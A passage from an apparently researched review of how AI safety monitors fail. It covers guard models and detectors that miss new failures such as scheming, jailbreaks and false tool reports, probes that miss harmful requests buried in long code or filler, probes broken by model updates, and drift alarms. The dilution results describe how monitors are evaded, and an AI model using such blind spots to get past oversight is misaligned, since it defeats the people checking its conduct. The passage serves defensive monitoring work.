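| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
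| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven new kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper's main averages are higher (38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% with both detectors) because they include the familiar unsafe conversations in the first row. With or without those conversations, the detectors added seven or eight percentage points, but the monitor still missed most of the new failures.

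The detectors hardly helped with the paper's own example, false reports about tools. The guard model caught 0.6% of these reports, less than the 1% of safe conversations it flagged by mistake. Adding the distance detector raised the share caught to 2.7%, the best result in the table.

A developer could get much of the same benefit without a detector. When Feng's team let the guard model on its own flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, its headline average rose from 38.8% to 44.1%. Combining five guard models didn't help, because their scores were too similar. The researchers also point out that a small guard model with detectors can match one 20 times its size without them. That was true of the Qwen models they tested (36.7% against 36.0%) but not of the Gemma models, where the smallest with both detectors reached 34.8% and the largest alone reached 40.4%.

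More varied training data helped more than the detectors did. For each kind of failure, the team trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six kinds. The average share of failures caught rose to 51.8%, with scheming at 81.6% and hidden tool use at 40.7%. Some of this improvement comes from similarities between the tests, such as those between the two kinds of tool failure. For insecure code, which is unlike the rest, the share caught rose only to 1.9%. Adding every known kind of failure to the training data therefore seems a sensible first step, but it won't prepare a monitor for a very different one.

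### Unfamiliar but harmless, familiar but harmful

These detectors respond to unfamiliarity, so they may flag harmless conversations and miss harmful ones that look familiar. MOOD tests for the first error with 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with the distance detector added.

If a service has a million harmless conversations a day and 2% are in a language absent from training, then at these rates the monitor would raise about 19,700 false alarms a day on the new language and 9,800 on everything else. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the distance detector's reference data cut its false alarms on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, without reducing the share of failures it caught. To apply this fix, someone must first notice the problem and confirm that the conversations are harmless. MOOD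 also has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't show whether the detector would then treat those as familiar.

The second half of the objection is harder to fix. Feng and colleagues plotted the internal numbers of a larger guard model and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling answers lay along the same line, so the distance detector helped relatively little with them. Insecure code and the tool failures lay further from the line and showed the largest relative gains, though from almost nothing. Even on this larger model, the detector raised the share of insecure code caught only from 0% to 3.2%.

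The team suggests that a network can discard distinctions that didn't matter in training. If no training conversation was unsafe because of a failed function call, the guard model may not have learned to represent that failure clearly. A distance calculated from its internal numbers may then be small, even if the conversation looks strange to a person.

A classifier can also seem better than it is because it favors familiar text. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) studied reward models, which are classifiers that choose the better of two answers. One trained on questions about Python programming was 84% accurate on questions about American history. Such results arose partly because the reward models tended to prefer unsurprising text. They often failed on examples designed so that the wrong answer was the one most like ordinary internet text.

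### Longer inputs and updated models

An input can also be unfamiliar just because it is long. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affected monitors that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because long ones took a lot of computing resources to process. The test included harmful requests placed among large amounts of computer code, as well as ordinary coding requests that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, including the attached code.

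| Monitor | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe that gives some tokens more weight | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same design, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Redesigned probe, trained on short prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked for a verdict | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

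The first probe fails because ordinary text lowers the average score of a harmful prompt. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 3, each ordinary token scores −0.5, and the probe flags a prompt if its average is above 0. The request alone averages 3. With 950 tokens of code added, the average falls to (150 − 475)/1,000 = −0.325, and the probe doesn't flag the prompt. The redesigned probe calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so the added code doesn't hide the request.

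Using the highest score can instead cause false alarms, because a long prompt has more harmless passages that might score highly by chance. One variant, which used the highest-scoring individual tokens, caught every long harmful prompt but also flagged 82% of the long ordinary ones. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. Both solutions depended on someone thinking to test long inputs, because the short-prompt results gave no sign of the problem. The team's findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

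Guard models from many developers miss more harmful text when it sits inside a longer passage. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed harmful texts in neutral passages from Wikipedia and tested 15 guard models, counting a model's strict and loose settings as separate models. As the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000, the share of harmful texts the models caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points. WildGuard's share fell from 86% to 0.1%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell only from 84% to 69%.

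Chen and colleagues also made long inputs by repeating the harmful text, to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. The share caught fell from 85% to 68% with repeated text and from 76% to 25% with harmless filler. Most of the drop with filler therefore came from dilution. Splitting a long input into pieces and checking each one improved the average result of six guard models by 22%, but each piece is another chance for a false alarm.

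A probe can also stop working when developers update the model whose internal numbers it reads. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) imitated such updates by adding noise to the numbers that represent each text. The AUC of a classifier for toxic comments fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

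By the paper's own formula, the random noise in each of the 896 numbers adds up to about 60% of the length of the original list. That is a large change, although the paper describes the noise as tiny, equivalent to a turn of about one degree. The researchers warn that real updates may change the numbers differently. The experiment supports retesting a probe after every update, but it doesn't show how often updates break one.

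### Alarms on the monitor's scores

An operator can also monitor a safety classifier's scores over time with a two-sample test. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tested how well this works when harmless traffic is varied. With a threshold set using one kind of harmless prompt, the alarm went off falsely in 4.3% of tests. The false alarm rate rose to 23.4% on a mixture of prompts from five sources, including conversations, code and creative writing. Resetting the threshold using the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

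This is a strong reason to calibrate an alarm on the traffic it will monitor. The exact increase is less certain, because the experiment used one classifier and a mixture of 3,768 prompts built to resemble real traffic. The mixture also left out prompts that the classifier scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing prompts. If most of those were harmless, the classifier had a serious accuracy problem that the score alarm's false alarm rate doesn't include.

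The study tested whether the alarm detected changes in the classifier's scores, not whether it detected a loss of accuracy. In its main tests, the prompts were harmless at first and then mostly harmful. A good classifier should give harmful prompts higher scores, so the alarm could go off because the classifier was working. One set of tests used long texts with a harmful passage inside, but the software kept only the first 1,000 characters. This left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples, and the alarm still typically went off within 25 to 47 inputs.

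Small changes are harder to detect. In a simulation, the alarm detected new inputs at least 80% of the time only once they made up about 20% of the traffic. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate when new inputs made up only 4% of the traffic, but it took about 930 inputs. Its reliability on mixed traffic is uncertain, because it gave false alarms in 100% of tests in one run and 6.6% in another.

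The study also found a simpler way for a monitor to fail without warning. Some language models reason before they answer, and a tight output limit can cut them off before they give a score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each, and the software recorded a default score instead. Operators should count these empty replies as failures. Otherwise, it will look as if the monitor checked every conversation.

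Changes that matter for safety may hardly affect the overall text or the classifier's scores. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a toxicity filter on older comments from news sites and tested it on comments from 2017. The alarm for changes in the text did not go off, since the measured distance was 0.08 and the threshold was 0.30. The filter's average uncertainty, its average toxicity score and the share of comments it flagged also barely changed. But attacks on people's identity rose by 3.3 percentage points, and toxic comments that the filter missed rose by 1.2 points, to 7.7% of all comments.

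Only the signals that used human labels revealed the problem. The rise in missed comments was modest, and the researchers chose the alarm thresholds themselves, so a more sensitive text alarm might have gone off. It would probably also have gone off more often for harmless changes.

Xin and colleagues then retrained the filter on 800 recent comments, chosen mainly because the filter was likely to get them wrong. The share of toxic comments it caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8%. Retraining on 800 randomly chosen comments, balanced between toxic and harmless, gave 85.0%. Judging by the published figures, a third of the comments in the second test were toxic, compared with half in the first, so the results don't show which way of choosing comments is better. Both methods need recent comments with correct labels. For live use, the team suggests delayed human reviews or weaker substitutes, such as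 disagreement between models.
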